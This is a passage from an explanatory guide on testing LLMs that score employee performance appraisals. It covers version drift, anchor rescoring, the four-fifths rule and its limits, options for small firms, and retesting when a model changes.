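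The correction applies only to one version of one model with one set of instructions. The company should use a dated version where the supplier offers one, avoid changing it during a review round, and have the model rescore a small set of anchors on a regular schedule and after every change. Sunkavalli estimated that comparing 20 essays under the old and new versions would detect four of the five shifts in severity at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

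Under the formula for matched pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a check of 20 appraisals can reliably detect a shift of about 0.3 points, while detecting a shift of 0.1 would take 196. The company should decide how large a shift would change someone's promotion or pay before choosing how many appraisals to recheck.

### Checking the results by group

An employer could do a trial run on all 300 staff, without using the scores yet, to see whether ratings differ between groups. Name swaps can't show this, because people in different groups may also have different managers, tasks or comments in their files.

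The Uniform Guidelines contain a rough test called the four-fifths rule. The employer divides each group's rate of favourable results by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of a disproportionate effect. If 30% of one group and 21% of another get the top rating, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the threshold.

The rule works poorly with small groups. A gap at least as large as the one between 30% and 21% would occur by chance about 14% of the time with 100 people in each group, but less than 1% of the time with 400 in each. The Guidelines make allowances for small numbers, so an employer should report a significance test as well as the ratio.

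The ratio can also hide a serious difference at the bottom of the scale. Suppose 2% of one group and 4% of another get the lowest rating, which could lead to dismissal. People in the second group are twice as likely to get that rating, but the shares that avoid it are 98% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.98 passes easily.

A low ratio doesn't show where the gap comes from. If the name swaps found nothing, the company should look at the managers' comments and at who gets which assignments. It should not simply raise one group's scores until the ratio reaches 0.80. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam after White firefighters outscored others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that throwing them out was discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have been liable for using them. Changing the system for everybody before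 any score counts carries less legal risk than changing results afterwards.

An employer needs data on race and sex for this check. The EEOC wants to stop collecting such data from companies, but some state laws may still require employers to keep it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. New York City's audits of promotion tools also use a similar ratio, though the city sets no pass mark.

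### Can a small firm do this?

A firm with 25 employees has too few staff for a study like this. It could still run the tests that change a review's tone or swap names, because the reviews can come from earlier years, other firms or a writer who invents them. But it can't learn much from comparing groups of eight people or estimating a correlation from 25.

Small firms could pool their data through a trade association or rely on the supplier's tests. The Uniform Guidelines encourage employers to cooperate on validation studies and let them use a test publisher's evidence if the jobs are similar enough. The Guidelines don't accept a product's reputation or advertising as evidence. A supplier that wants customers to trust its tests should publish the model version, the instructions, the number of cases and all the results, including the failures, and let someone independent repeat the tests.

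A supplier's test, even a good one, can't set a firm's severity correction. When Sunkavalli asked the models for one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity on the same essays shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. Changing the appraisal form could have a similar effect, so the firm would need its own anchors. Even a small firm can manage ten, which in the essay study achieved about three quarters of the improvement that 100 did.

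### What if there is no good criterion?

In many jobs, nobody can say precisely what a correct rating would be. According to the National Academies' volume, every measure of performance has drawbacks, and the right choice depends mostly on what the organisation wants to achieve.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 avoid much of this difficulty. Two reviews that contain the same facts should get the same score, whatever the correct score is. When the records are random, there are no real patterns to find. A company with no good criterion can therefore detect several kinds of bias. But it can't show that the model measures performance, because a model could treat everyone equally and still reward something irrelevant, such as the length of the review. Without that evidence, the company shouldn't base pay or promotion on the score.

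*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* takes the stricter position that models are inappropriate for high-stakes judgements of individuals, including performance evaluations, except as advice under strict human oversight, because such decisions require an accountable person. More accurate scores wouldn't answer this objection. A company that shows managers a model's score only as advice still needs to test the model for bias, because people in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment followed biased recommendations most of the time.

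### When the model changes

A new version of the model could invalidate any of these results, so the company has to test it again. It can reuse most of the expensive work, including the panel's scores, the rewritten reviews, the paired names and the shuffled files, as long as the job and the appraisal form stay the same. Running the new version on them costs little. The company should keep the anchor cases private, because a later model might otherwise be trained on them and their scores.

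A supplier may also withdraw the old version in the middle of a review round, as happened when Sunkavalli lost Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay study. The employer would then have to test the new version and rescore everyone with it, so that colleagues competing for the same promotion don't get scores from different models. The schedule should leave managers enough time to finish the reviews without the model if the new version fails.
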